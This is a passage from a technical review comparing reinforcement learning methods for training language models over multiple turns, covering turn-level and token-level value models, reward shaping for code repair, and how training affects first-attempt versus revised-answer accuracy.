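| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO scored highest in every row. It beat token-level PPO by at most 0.03 on WebShop, which may be due to chance, but by 19% and 29% on Sokoban.

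GRPO collapsed in three of the five settings. The researchers tried to stabilize the WebShop run by removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, and using more questions with fewer rollouts each. Only the last change helped, and it merely delayed the collapse. They attribute the collapses to noisy sampled baselines and to the shared advantage, which is the same for easy and hard turns. On WebShop the methods also differed in question variety, with 256 questions in a PPO batch and only 16 in a GRPO batch. On Sokoban both methods used 16 rollouts per question, so question variety can't explain the collapses there.

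Turn-PPO also clipped a much larger share of its updates on Sokoban. Small changes to many tokens can push a whole turn past the clipping limit. Li and colleagues see the extra clipping as protection, because a turn whose probability has moved too far stops contributing to the update. The clipping may explain some of Turn-PPO's stability. Both the value predictions and the clipping differ between the two methods, so the comparison can't show which raised the reward.

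### A failed run and a ratio for the whole turn

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) examined a failed token-level PPO run in which a Qwen2.5-7B model was learning to answer questions with a search tool. Between about steps 250 and 300, its advantages began to vary widely and the share of valid tool calls collapsed. The gradient then exploded, and the success rate fell.

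The trouble had started slightly earlier, in formatting tokens that carry no reasoning. At steps 243 and 247, angle brackets and other formatting symbols made up most of the tokens with ratios outside PPO's clipping limits. After step 250, the model increasingly broke the required format, so its tool calls failed.

The researchers' first remedy is to give all tokens in a turn the same ratio, the geometric mean of their individual ratios. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a turn has 500 tokens. About 5% of single-token ratios then fall outside the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, compared with over 90% of the products of a turn's ratios and almost none of their geometric means. This explains how Turn-PPO could clip more than token-level PPO while the geometric mean method clips less.

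The value model in this method still predicts at every token, but the shared ratio gives all tokens in a turn the same credit, which is the average of their separate advantages, with clipped tokens counted as zero. This credit can differ from what one prediction per turn would give. For example, the false claim lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3. With λ = 1, the tokens up to the claim have an advantage of −0.2, averaged over many revisions, and the later ones have zero. The whole attempt gets −0.1 if the claim comes halfway through, almost −0.2 if it comes at the end, and almost nothing if it comes at the start. A single prediction before the attempt would give −0.2 in all three cases.

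The shared ratio reduced the gradient's size by several orders of magnitude, but performance still dropped sharply at times. A second step was therefore added, which divides each update by the size of the gradient contribution that clipping removed whenever that size is above 1. With both changes, training stayed stable on two question-answering datasets.

The second step may matter more than the first. The researchers added it to GRPO, keeping token-level ratios, one shared advantage per rollout and no value model, and averaged 55.3% on five medical question sets. PPO with both steps averaged 53.9%, and the best checkpoint of their Search-R1 baseline averaged 46.1%. Ordinary PPO also deteriorated late in training on maths problems, where the model had no search tool, so the instability isn't limited to exchanges with many tool calls.

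### What carries over from agents to revision

None of these experiments trains a model to revise an answer. One uses maths problems, and the others use agents that search, shop or push boxes. The arithmetic of λ is the same for revision, but it matters more because the turns are longer. In WebShop, a turn is a short piece of reasoning followed by one search or click, whereas a single attempt at a hard maths problem can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

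Long turns also make a turn-level prediction less informative. A turn with a single click is either useful or not, but a failed solution may contain nine good steps and one bad one, and all ten receive the same negative turn-level advantage.

The argument about irregular transitions applies to code repair, where a test log arrives between attempts. It is weaker for intrinsic self-correction, where only a fixed instruction is inserted between the two attempts. Prediction errors also have less chance to build up over two or three turns than over ten.

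### RLEF: one prediction per program

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) provides a direct test for code repair. It trained Llama 3.1 models on competitive programming problems with up to three attempts each. After a failed attempt, the model sees the results of a few public tests. Once a program passes those tests or the attempts run out, the final program is also run on a larger set of private tests. The reward is 1 if it passes every test and −1 otherwise.

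In RLEF, the language model chooses one token at a time, but the value model predicts once per turn, at the last token of the prompt. With no discount, the advantage of each program is the sum of all rewards from that point on, minus the prediction. Every turn is therefore credited with the full final reward, and the value model serves only as a baseline.

Suppose the value model predicts −0.4 for the problem and −0.7 after a failed first program. If the second program passes, the first gets an advantage of +1.4 and the second +1.7. If the second fails and ends the exchange, the advantages are −0.6 and −0.3. A prediction of −0.7 corresponds to a 15% chance of success, so the failed first program's advantage averages −0.3, the amount by which it lowered the expected reward.

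The researchers trained the 8B model again, this time with a value model that predicts at every token. The table gives the share of problems solved, with three programs allowed per problem.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Validation problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 10.5% |
| RLEF, turn-level values | 17.2% | 16.0% |
| RLEF, token-level values | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| RLEF without test feedback | 12.2% | 10.9% |
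| Training on single programs | 10.2% | 10.9% |

Token-level values lost a little under half of the improvement. Decay can't be the reason, because both versions compute the advantage as the full return minus a prediction, which corresponds to λ = 1. In theory, the token-level version should be less noisy, since its baseline can account for the part of the program already written, but its predictions were probably too inaccurate to provide that benefit. The gap is about five of 117 validation problems and four of 165 test problems, and the table has one result per method, so the evidence for turn-level values is useful but not conclusive.

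In early experiments, Gehring and colleagues found that with only the final reward, the model could start writing invalid code in turns before the last one, so they added a penalty of 0.2 for each invalid response. They also changed the KL penalty to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of their product, which favoured short responses, especially before the final turn.

The trained models made larger changes to their programs and repaired more failures than the untrained models, which often repeated a program even though the feedback pointed out its errors. When the researchers replaced the feedback with test results from an unrelated problem, repairs became much rarer, so the trained models were using the feedback. Given three independent tries instead of an exchange, the 8B model solved 9.7% of test problems after training, down from 11.8% before, so its improvement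 came from revising.

Training on single programs produced little of this improvement on the 8B model. On the 70B model, it raised the share of test problems solved in an exchange from 27.5% to 32.9%, while RLEF raised it to 40.1%. In PAG's maths experiments, by contrast, training on single attempts produced most of the improvement that direct two-attempt training did. Test feedback lets the model learn something in later turns that it can't learn from first attempts.

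### ReVeal: predictions per token, rewards per turn

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ReVeal*, kept value predictions at token level and added rewards at turn level. Their language model writes a program, writes test cases that serve as a critique of it, sees the results, and revises the program.

The final reward is up to 1 for correct formatting plus 5 times the share of hidden tests that the last program passes. Three further rewards apply to single turns:

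- The first program earns 5 times its own share of hidden tests passed.
- A later program earns only its improvement over the previous one, on the same scale.
- A set of test cases earns the share that a known correct solution passes.

The reward for a later program is also credited to the test cases just before it, but to nothing earlier. The reward for test cases is credited only to the turn in which the model writes them, so the model can't gain reward by writing a trivial program that is easy to test.

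Suppose the first program passes 40% of the hidden tests, the revision passes all of them, and 80% of the model's test cases are valid. If we leave out any test cases written after the revision, the returns are as follows.

| Turn | Own reward | Reward from the next program | Final reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 2.0 | 0 | 6 | 8.0 |
| Test cases | 0.8 | 3.0 | 6 | 9.8 |
| Revision | 3.0 | 0 | 6 | 9.0 |

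The method then subtracts the value model's prediction at each token from these returns, with λ and γ both equal to 1. A first program that passed everything would have a return of 11, so failing on purpose brings no benefit. The individual programs' rewards add up to the last program's score, as in potential-based shaping, because the design includes the first attempt's term, which SCoRe leaves out.

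Passing the next program's reward back to the test cases also encourages the model to write tests that expose mistakes, since these can improve the next program. Without this reward, the model could copy the example from the problem statement, which is always a valid test but may find no errors.

On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 26.6% of problems before this training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single programs raised this to 33.9%. The ReVeal exchange reached 37.5% with only the final reward and 38.0% with turn rewards added, so nearly all of the gain over single programs came from the exchange and its tools.

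Turn rewards had a clearer effect on the intermediate turns. With only the final reward, first programs became less accurate late in training even though the final ones kept improving, and the outputs grew longer. With turn rewards, both first and final programs kept improving. The share of valid test cases rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and more steadily than without turn rewards.

With λ and γ at 1, every token in a long exchange gets the same final reward, which counts against Jin and colleagues' suggestion that a final reward favours later tokens. A likelier explanation is that the first program matters less when the model revises well. If p is the chance of final success after a right first program and q is the chance after a wrong one, getting the first program right raises the chance of success by p − q. This difference shrinks as the model gets better at repairing wrong programs.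 ReVeal's turn rewards give the first program up to 5 points, however well the model can repair it.

### The argument that repair needs no credit across turns

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that code repair needs neither a value model nor rewards passed between turns. Whether a program is correct depends on the problem and the program, not on earlier attempts. A correct program is always a possible next output, however bad the last one was, so they call the task one-step recoverable.

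The formal definition uses the advantage of an action under the best possible policy, A*(s, a), and requires it to be at most 1. That condition excludes nothing, because no action can be better than the best one and A* is never positive. The definition in *COBALT* (2026), which treats code repair as a contextual bandit, supplies the missing lower limit:

−1 ≤ A*(s, a) ≤ 0

A bad program can then lose at most one unit of reward. Both papers derive this by setting the value of a program equal to its own score, which ignores the remaining turns. Including those turns strengthens the argument, because if tests reveal the failure and another turn is available, the best policy will write a correct program next, so the wrong one reduces the return only by the discount for the delay.

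µCode, the method based on this argument, replaces reinforcement learning with imitation. It collects exchanges from the current model and trains a verifier to score programs. For each problem, it then trains the model to write the highest-scoring sampled program at every turn of every exchange collected for that problem. Jain and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best policy then grows at most linearly with the number of turns, rather than quadratically as in tasks where mistakes can't be undone.

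The weak point is that recoverability describes the best possible policy, which would not need to revise. Real models recover from some attempts far more easily than from others, so the value of an attempt depends on what the model can do next, which A* does not measure.

Training also does little to make the model use the feedback. The target is the same regardless of the test results, so a large enough model can fit the training problems using only the problem statement. This resembles the ambiguity behind behaviour collapse.

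The results are mixed. The table gives accuracy after up to three turns. Multi-STaR, the baseline, imitates the untrained model's successful exchanges.

| Model and test | Untrained | Multi-STaR | µCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MBPP | 38.9% | 36.7% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HumanEval | 29.3% | 33.5% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 58.9% | 57.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 60.4% | 59.8% | 57.9% |

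µCode improved on the untrained model in two of the four rows. It did better when the model wrote five programs per turn and the verifier chose one, but on the 8B model it was then within about a point of the alternatives. There is no comparison in the table with PPO or another method that passes reward between turns. In MURPHY's later tests, µCode trailed a method that does so in every row.

### Turn rewards from estimated progress

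A frozen language model can also replace a trained value model. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents on questions with short known answers. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability of the correct answer given the exchange so far. A search that returns good evidence raises this probability, even if the agent later makes a mistake.

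Let d be the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant of 0.1. The reward for a turn is

log( d before the turn / d after the turn )

which is 0.69 if the turn halves d and zero if it changes nothing. The ratio makes progress near the answer count for more. Reducing the negative log-probability from 0.2 to 0.1 earns about 0.41, while going from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. The rewards of successive turns add up to the total change, so an agent can't collect more by making pointless searches.

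A search may prove useful only when the agent opens one of the results. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own reward and those of the next two turns, with a discount of 0.8 per turn. It adds some of the final outcome to the last few turns and combines the result with the ordinary GRPO advantage.

Qwen3-4B averaged 34.0 across four search benchmarks with TRACE and 29.5 with GRPO, while Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 38.1 with TRACE and 32.5 with GRPO. On one of the benchmarks, the 4B model scored 30.0 with GRPO, 32.4 when the turn reward was the plain change in log-probability, and 35.5 with the log-ratio. Looking too many turns ahead lowered the score to 28.9. Each ablation was run once, so the smaller differences are only suggestive.

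For example, in revision, suppose the frozen model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 at the start, 0.9 after a right attempt and 0.05 after a wrong one. In rollout A, the wrong attempt then gets −0.25 and the repair +2.71. In D, the right attempt gets +2.46 and the spoiled revision −2.71. These signs are sensible, but averaging over later turns with the discount of 0.8 gives A's wrong first attempt +1.07 and D's right one only +0.16. An exchange of two attempts has no delayed evidence, so the version without look-ahead suits it better.

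For attempts, the checker already supplies most of this information, so the method would be more useful for critiques. A critique that locates the mistake should make the right answer more probable before anyone writes a revision, and measuring this takes one pass of a frozen model instead of eight sampled revisions. The method would also reward a critique that just states the answer. Tao and colleagues validated it only on short answers that they could compare with a known answer. Code is harder because many different programs solve the same problem, and the probability of one reference program is weak evidence about the others.

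## Two-level actor-critic designs

Turn-level values can't identify the faulty step in a solution, and token-level values can do so only when they are accurate. In two-level designs, the upper level assigns credit to each turn as a whole, and the lower level converts that credit into updates for the individual tokens.

### ArCHer's turn-level functions

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, proposed this split for agents that play text games or shop online. Their upper level has two learned functions. V(s) predicts the return from state s, like PPO's value model. Q(s, a) predicts the return if the model writes turn a in state s and then carries on as usual. The turn's advantage is the difference between them. Training minimises two losses and maximises a policy objective:

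Q loss: ( Q(s, a) − r − γ V′(s′) )²

V loss: ( V(s) − Q′(s, a) )², where the current model has just written a

policy objective: ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) · Σ log π(token | s, earlier tokens)

Here r is the turn's reward, s′ is the next state, and V′ and Q′ are more slowly updated copies of the V and Q networks. The Q loss uses a temporal-difference backup. The target for one turn contains the prediction for the next, so reward propagates back a whole turn at a time. The policy objective is REINFORCE weighted by the turn's advantage.

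PPO discards its exchanges after each round of updates, while ArCHer stores them for reuse, because the Q loss needs only a turn, its reward and the state that followed. During the policy update, the current model writes new turns from stored states and Q scores them, without interacting with the game or website.

In the basic version, every token in a turn gets the same advantage. Credit differs between tokens only in a variant with an extra network that predicts the turn's advantage from the text written so far. This variant weights each token by the advantage minus that prediction. If the networks are accurate, a false claim and the text before it share the blame, as they do on average in token-level PPO with λ = 1.

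The main experiments used GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters. In Twenty Questions, the model has to guess a hidden word and loses a point for each unsuccessful turn. Token-level PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. The paper's claimed hundredfold gain in sample efficiency comes from this comparison, though −17 is still close to the worst possible return of −20. ArCHer also beat the other trained baselines on the four hardest of the five tasks.

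Storing old exchanges helped keep training stable. Training became unstable when the store held only the latest 48 rollouts. The extra token network helped a lot in Guess My City, where turns are longer and more varied than in the other games.

Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for turn-level values. Their worst-case bound on the squared error of the advantages is γ√L times larger for a token-level value function than for a turn-level one, where γ is the discount and L is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With a discount of 0.95 and 64 tokens, the factor is 7.6. The factor compares two upper bounds, so the actual errors may differ much less.

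### A wrong attempt that is easy to repair

None of ArCHer's tasks involves revising an answer, but we can work out what its functions would have to learn. Suppose first attempts at the remainder problem fall into three groups and there is no discount.

| First attempt | Share | Chance of a right revision | Advantage if only the revision earns a reward | Advantage if both attempts do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
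| Right | 40% | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Wrong because of one slip | 20% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Wrong method | 40% | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

If only the revision earns a reward, V should predict 0.5 for the problem. Q should predict 0.5 for the attempt with the slip and 0.1 for the attempt with the wrong method, although the checker scores both zero. The attempt with the slip then gets no credit or blame, because Q and V are equal, whether or not its revision worked.

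Q can learn this only in stages. It first learns from the checker's scores which revisions are right. V then averages Q over new revisions of the same attempt to estimate how often the current model can repair it. Finally, Q for the first attempt moves toward that average. If Q overrates fluent but wrong revisions, V will be too high after bad attempts, and training will credit those attempts for repairs that never happened.

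If the checker is fast, training could skip the first stage and score the new revisions directly. Averaging those scores gives the Monte Carlo estimate used in branching. A learned Q function is more useful when checking is slow, or when the function generalises well enough to judge an attempt without sampling several revisions.

### What SCoRe has in common with ArCHer

Aviral Kumar proposed the idea for ArCHer and later co-led the work on SCoRe, but SCoRe did not adopt ArCHer's value functions. It uses REINFORCE with a KL penalty, an approach already common in single-turn training. The SCoRe paper lists ArCHer among earlier value-based methods and says that developing new reinforcement learning algorithms is not its focus.

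ArCHer and SCoRe both weight a token-level policy gradient by a turn-level score. ArCHer learns this score, whereas SCoRe computes it from the checker's results and the improvement bonus. Because SCoRe's turn-level discount is zero, an ArCHer-style Q-function would only predict the turn's own reward, which SCoRe can already calculate.

### SWEET-RL and the hidden reference solution

A value model can also use information that the policy doesn't have. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, train a turn-level advantage model that sees the reference solution. Yifei Zhou was the first author of both this paper and ArCHer. With c as the hidden solution, the advantage of a turn is the average over its tokens of

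log( π_A(token | s, c, earlier tokens) / π_ref(token | s, c, earlier tokens) )

where π_A is the advantage model and π_ref is a frozen copy of its starting version.

The training data are pairs of exchanges on the same task, one with a higher final reward than the other. The loss is

−log σ( β · (sum of advantages in the better exchange − sum in the worse one) )

where σ is the logistic function and β a constant. This loss depends only on the sums. If A is the better exchange and C the worse, A's credit could go to its wrong first attempt or to its successful revision without changing the loss. The model has to learn the difference from many pairs, in which similar wrong attempts appear on both sides.

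The policy then generates 16 candidates for each turn, and the advantage model ranks them. Training pairs one candidate from the top half with one from the bottom half and applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the higher-ranked candidate relative to the lower-ranked one. The policy never receives the reference solution, and this stage needs no new conversations.

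Zhou and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with a simulated human partner. In one, the model asks questions about a Python function and then writes it. In the other, it drafts a web page, receives a description of how the page differs from the reference, and redrafts it, for up to ten rounds. The web-page task is the closest test of revision for any of these two-level designs.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Function passes every test | Page is closer to the reference than GPT-4o's |
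|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Imitating successful exchanges | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| DPO on whole exchanges | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |

On the programming task, the success rate fell to 31.2% when the advantage model couldn't see the reference solution, which is worse than DPO on whole exchanges. Turn-level credit alone therefore didn't produce the gain. Replacing the average log-probability with a newly trained output layer gave 36.2%. When the log-probability wasn't divided by the number of tokens, the policy's replies kept getting shorter and success fell to 3.6%.

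The evidence for web pages is weaker. SWEET-RL's lead over DPO is 27 of 500 pages, and the average similarity to the reference rose only from 76.9 to 77.7. The advantage model used a newly trained output layer on this task because the reference was an image, and there are no ablations on the task. The scores also cover only the final page, so they don't show whether each redraft improved on the one before.

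For maths, the hidden information could be a worked solution. It would help an advantage model detect that 192 doesn't leave remainder 1, but it wouldn't directly show how easily the policy could fix the error.

### VETTA: token credit centred within the turn

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, estimate values at both levels with one network that has two output layers, or heads. The turn head predicts the return before each turn, and the token head predicts it before each token. The method runs GAE separately at the two levels and gives each token the advantage

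turn advantage + α · (token advantage − average token advantage in that turn)

The term in brackets averages zero over the turn, so the turn advantage sets the average credit and α controls how much credit varies between tokens.

At token level, λ and γ are both 1 and rewards come only at the ends of turns, so every token's advantage within a turn contains the same return. Subtracting the turn's mean advantage cancels that return and leaves the value model's average prediction for the turn minus its prediction before the token. The variation within a turn therefore depends only on the value model, not on whether the exchange succeeded.

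Suppose the false claim comes halfway through an attempt and lowers the prediction from 0.5 to 0.3. The average prediction is 0.4, so the bracket is −0.1 for everything up to and including the claim and +0.1 for the rest. With a turn advantage of −0.2 and α = 1, the totals are −0.3 and −0.1. In this rollout, the correct steps before the claim get as much blame as the claim. That blame cancels over many rollouts, because other continuations of the same steps succeed.

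The size of the remaining effect depends on where the mistake occurs. If the predictions are accurate and turns have similar lengths, a token's credit averages its true advantage multiplied by

1 + α · (share of the turn still to come)

With α = 3, the value used for WebShop, a mistake at the start of a turn counts about four times as much as an equally harmful one at the end.

The table gives success rates on Sokoban and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks.

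| Training | Sokoban, reward mainly for success | Sokoban, reward for progress too | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| Token-level PPO | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

VETTA also led on WebShop and on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, but Turn-PPO came within 1.2 points of it on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-7B. On Sokoban and ScienceWorld, Turn-PPO achieved most of VETTA's improvement over token-level PPO. The paper's error bars come from running the same trained model with three sampling seeds, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

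Chen and colleagues compared different ways of combining the credit on WebShop, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Credit given to the policy | Success with both heads trained | Success with only the matching head trained |
|---|---|---|
| Token advantage | 67.4% | 44.8% |
| Turn advantage | 59.8% | 68.0% |
| Turn advantage + 3 × token advantage | 55.0% | – |
| Turn advantage + 3 × centred token advantage | 72.8% | – |

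Centring raised success by 17.8 points over direct addition. But direct addition counts the sampled outcome about four times, which adds noise and may make the updates larger. A run with a smaller α and no centring would be a useful control. Training the extra head raised success by 22.6 points with token-only credit but lowered it by 8.2 points with turn-only credit. This difference is hard to explain and may partly reflect variation between runs.

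The weight α needs tuning for each task. Raising it from 1 to 3 increased VETTA's success rate on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8% but reduced it on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%. With α = 1, VETTA would not have led on WebShop.

### FACTOR: fix the turn's credit, then distribute it

*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two decisions more strictly. Its method, FACTOR, first gives each turn the undiscounted surprise from the GAE formula as its credit. The prediction is the rollout's baseline at the start and zero at the end, so the turns' credits add up to the rollout's advantage.

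In the earlier GAE example, the wrong attempt gets an advantage of −0.2 and the repair gets +0.7. If the value model mistakenly predicts 0.6 after the attempt, the advantages become +0.1 and +0.4. They sum to +0.5 in both cases, so preserving the total doesn't stop training from reinforcing the wrong attempt.

FACTOR then multiplies the turn's credit by a separate multiplier for each token. A frozen copy of the current model is given the environment's response to the turn and recalculates the probability of each token. Tokens that become more probable in hindsight get more of any positive credit, and tokens that become less probable get more of any negative credit. The multipliers average 1 within a turn. Multipliers of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, for example, would turn a credit of −0.2 into −0.1, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. Because the multipliers are never negative, FACTOR, unlike VETTA, can't reverse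 the sign of a turn's credit for any token.

The loss averages over the tokens in each turn and then over turns, so a long turn doesn't count for more than a short one with the same credit.

FACTOR applies this scheme only to the command that the agent executes, such as "go to shelf". The reasoning before the command keeps the shared advantage of the whole rollout. A maths attempt consists almost entirely of reasoning, so using FACTOR to train revision of maths answers would need a different rule for which tokens receive turn-level credit.

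Ma and colleagues compared it with SERL, an earlier method that also adjusts token credit in hindsight but starts from one shared advantage. The success rates are for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4% | 64.3% | 35.5% |
| SERL | 89.8% | 80.0% | 44.7% |
| FACTOR | 92.0% | 82.4% | 48.9% |
| FACTOR, same credit for every turn | 89.9% | 80.5% | 45.4% |
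| FACTOR, same credit for every token in a turn | 92.2% | 80.8% | 46.8% |
| FACTOR, turn credits shuffled within a rollout | 90.8% | 82.5% | 44.9% |

FACTOR beat SERL in all nine comparisons between runs with the same seed. Giving every turn the same credit removed most of that lead, while distributing credit between tokens helped on only two of the three tasks. Shuffling the turn credits lowered performance by 4.0 points on ScienceWorld, so it mattered there which turn received which credit. Shuffling did not lower performance on WebShop, so the gain there is hard to attribute to more accurate turn credit.

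Neither VETTA nor FACTOR was tested on revising answers, but FACTOR's experiments include a somewhat similar case, actions that recover from a failed step. The sign of a turn's credit differed from that of the whole rollout for 13% of all actions, and about twice as often for these recoveries. An advantage shared across all turns is therefore particularly likely to differ in sign from FACTOR's credit for a recovery.

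### Extra networks and early errors

Two-level designs need more components than GRPO, and their credit is unreliable until the value estimates become accurate. ArCHer reduces this overhead by letting its turn-level functions share most of one network. *Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), whose method learns first from stored data, extends the sharing to the policy. The policy and turn-level value functions use the same frozen language model, and each adds a small number of its own weights.

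VETTA's value model keeps only the first two of the language model's 28 transformer blocks. On ALFWorld, this cut the value model's time per training step from 152 seconds to 20, and success was higher than with all 28 blocks. But the PPO and Turn-PPO baselines kept the full depth, so some of VETTA's lead may come from the smaller network rather than from how it combines credit. Two blocks may be enough to recognise that an agent has picked up the right object, but they seem unlikely to detect an arithmetic mistake. If they can't, VETTA's token credit would be of little use for maths.

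FACTOR adds only a small value network on top of the policy, but trains it on extra continuations from the middle of each rollout. These continuations multiply interactions with the environment by 3.5 and increase training time by a quarter. SERL still trailed FACTOR by 1.6 to 3.6 points when trained for the same GPU time. Like other forms of branching, the continuations also require a training setup that can restore earlier states.

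Early value errors slowed several of these methods. ArCHer at first improved more slowly than CHAI, which uses a turn-level value function to choose among a frozen model's outputs. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the time needed to reduce those errors. With 3,000 training samples, SWEET-RL did worse than DPO trained on whole exchanges, and it overtook DPO only with more samples.

Ma and colleagues compared FACTOR's value-based credit with separate estimates from 16 continuations. On ALFWorld, the two agreed in sign 79% of the time in the first ten training steps and 92% by steps 40 to 50. FACTOR therefore trains its value network for ten steps before using it. Skipping this warm-up lowered success by 1.1 to 1.5 points in a single run per task, so early errors did fairly little lasting harm.

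Short exchanges may also gain too little to justify the added complexity. On ALFWorld, FACTOR led SERL by 0.4 points in episodes of up to five actions and by 5.6 points in episodes with more than 20. The longest episodes made up 17% of the 134 test games, so the 5.6-point lead amounts to little more than one game.

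## What the choice does to first attempts and intermediate turns

Most of the results so far concern the final answer, but when a model answers only once, its first attempt is all that matters. Training on the final answer might improve the first attempt, leave it about the same, or make it worse because a later turn can correct it.

The table pairs each method with a baseline from the same paper. Arrows run from the first-attempt score to the last-attempt score. Scores are percentages, except for Kevin's, which are the mean speedup of the best kernel. "Single attempts" means the model trained on one answer per problem and revised only at test time. GRPO-MT is the baseline in *MURPHY* that gives every turn the final score.

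| Model and task | Attempts in training / test | Method | First → last | Baseline | First → last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 2 / 2 | SCoRe | 60.0 → 64.4 | Single attempts | 61.8 → 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 2 / 2 | PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | Single attempts | 61.6 → 62.4 |
| | 2 / 2 | Direct | 62.1 → 64.0 | | |
| | 2 / 2 | SCoRe, re-run | 61.9 → 63.9 | | |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 2 / 2 | PAG | 35.1 → 36.7 | Single attempts | 32.4 → 32.4 |
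| | 2 / 2 | Direct | 33.3 → 35.4 | | |
| | 2 / 2 | SCoRe, re-run | 32.0 → 35.2 | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four maths tests | 2 / 2 | PAG | 36.3 → 38.3 | Single attempts | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| | 2 / 2 | Direct | 35.8 → 36.9 | | |
| | 2 / 2 | SCoRe, re-run | 34.8 → 37.4 | | |
| QwQ-32B, GPU kernels | 4 / 8 | Kevin | slightly lower → 1.10 | Single attempts | slightly higher → 0.85 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HumanEval | 2 / 3 | MURPHY | 45.5 → 52.2 | GRPO-MT | 39.0 → 41.9 |
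| OLMo-2-7B, MBPP | 2 / 3 | MURPHY | 29.3 → 39.7 | GRPO-MT | 28.3 → 33.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 2 / 3 | MURPHY | 79.7 → 86.6 | GRPO-MT | 70.3 → 82.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 2 / 3 | MURPHY | 44.7 → 62.0 | GRPO-MT | 46.0 → 58.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, HumanEval | 2 / 3 | MURPHY | 92.5 → 95.7 | GRPO-MT | 89.0 → 93.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MBPP | 2 / 3 | MURPHY | 53.3 → 73.3 | GRPO-MT | 51.5 → 71.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 2 / 3 | MURPHY, IntraP pruning | 82.3 → 84.3 | MURPHY, full tree | 79.7 → 86.6 |
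| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 2 / 3 | MURPHY, IntraP pruning | 45.7 → 59.9 | MURPHY, full tree | 44.7 → 62.0 |

The experiments can't be ranked against one another. The maths models revise without outside information, while the coding models see test results. The scores are also calculated differently. Kumar and colleagues take one greedy answer per problem, Jiang and colleagues average over 32 samples, and *MURPHY* averages three runs. Baronio and colleagues count the fastest kernel from any turn of 16 exchanges, so Kevin's score can't fall as it gets more turns. The baselines differ too, and one of them, GRPO-MT, already trains on revisions.

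### How much the first attempt loses

Training for revision does little harm to first-attempt accuracy wherever the table gives figures. SCoRe's first attempts are 1.8 points behind those of single-attempt training, a difference of nine problems out of 500, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. SCoRe's second attempts are 5.0 points ahead.

In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, multi-turn training usually made first attempts slightly more accurate than single-attempt training did. PAG improved them by 0.6 to 2.7 points, and only the re-run of SCoRe on Llama made them worse, by 0.4 points. These gains may not come from better credit assignment, because an exchange with two attempts gives the model up to two solutions per problem to learn from, and training on revisions also improves first attempts.

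*MURPHY* attributes its results mainly to better revision and says one-shot performance was largely preserved. This fits the results for Qwen3-1.7B on MBPP, where first attempts gained 1.3 points over the untrained model's and last attempts gained 8.1. This is the only case where MURPHY's first attempts are worse than GRPO-MT's, by 1.3 points. But on HumanEval, OLMo's first attempts gained 8.3 points over the untrained model's and its last attempts gained 6.2, so revising added less after training than before. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-1.7B led the untrained model by 4.9 points at the first attempt and 6.8 at the third, so about 70% of the final lead was already present at the first attempt.

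MARS credits a failed program with the score of its best revision, which can weaken the incentive to get the first program right, but there is little sign of harm in the scores. With Qwen3-1.7B, first attempts on HumanEval were about a point better under MARS than under MERS, which averages over the revisions. On MBPP they were 0.3 points worse than under MERS with a discount of 1 and 1.8 points worse than with a discount of 0.9. With OLMo, first attempts were better under MARS on both tests, by 8.1 points on HumanEval and 1.5 on MBPP.

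Pruning changed the balance between attempts more clearly. IntraP prunes programs within each group, keeping the half that contribute most to the variation in reward. Compared with training on the full tree, it scored just over two points lower after three attempts, but its first attempts scored 2.7 points higher on HumanEval and 1.0 higher on MBPP. On HumanEval, revising added 6.9 points for the model trained on the full tree, equal to about a third of its first-attempt failures. Revising added 1.9 points for the model trained with IntraP, equal to 11% of its first-attempt failures.

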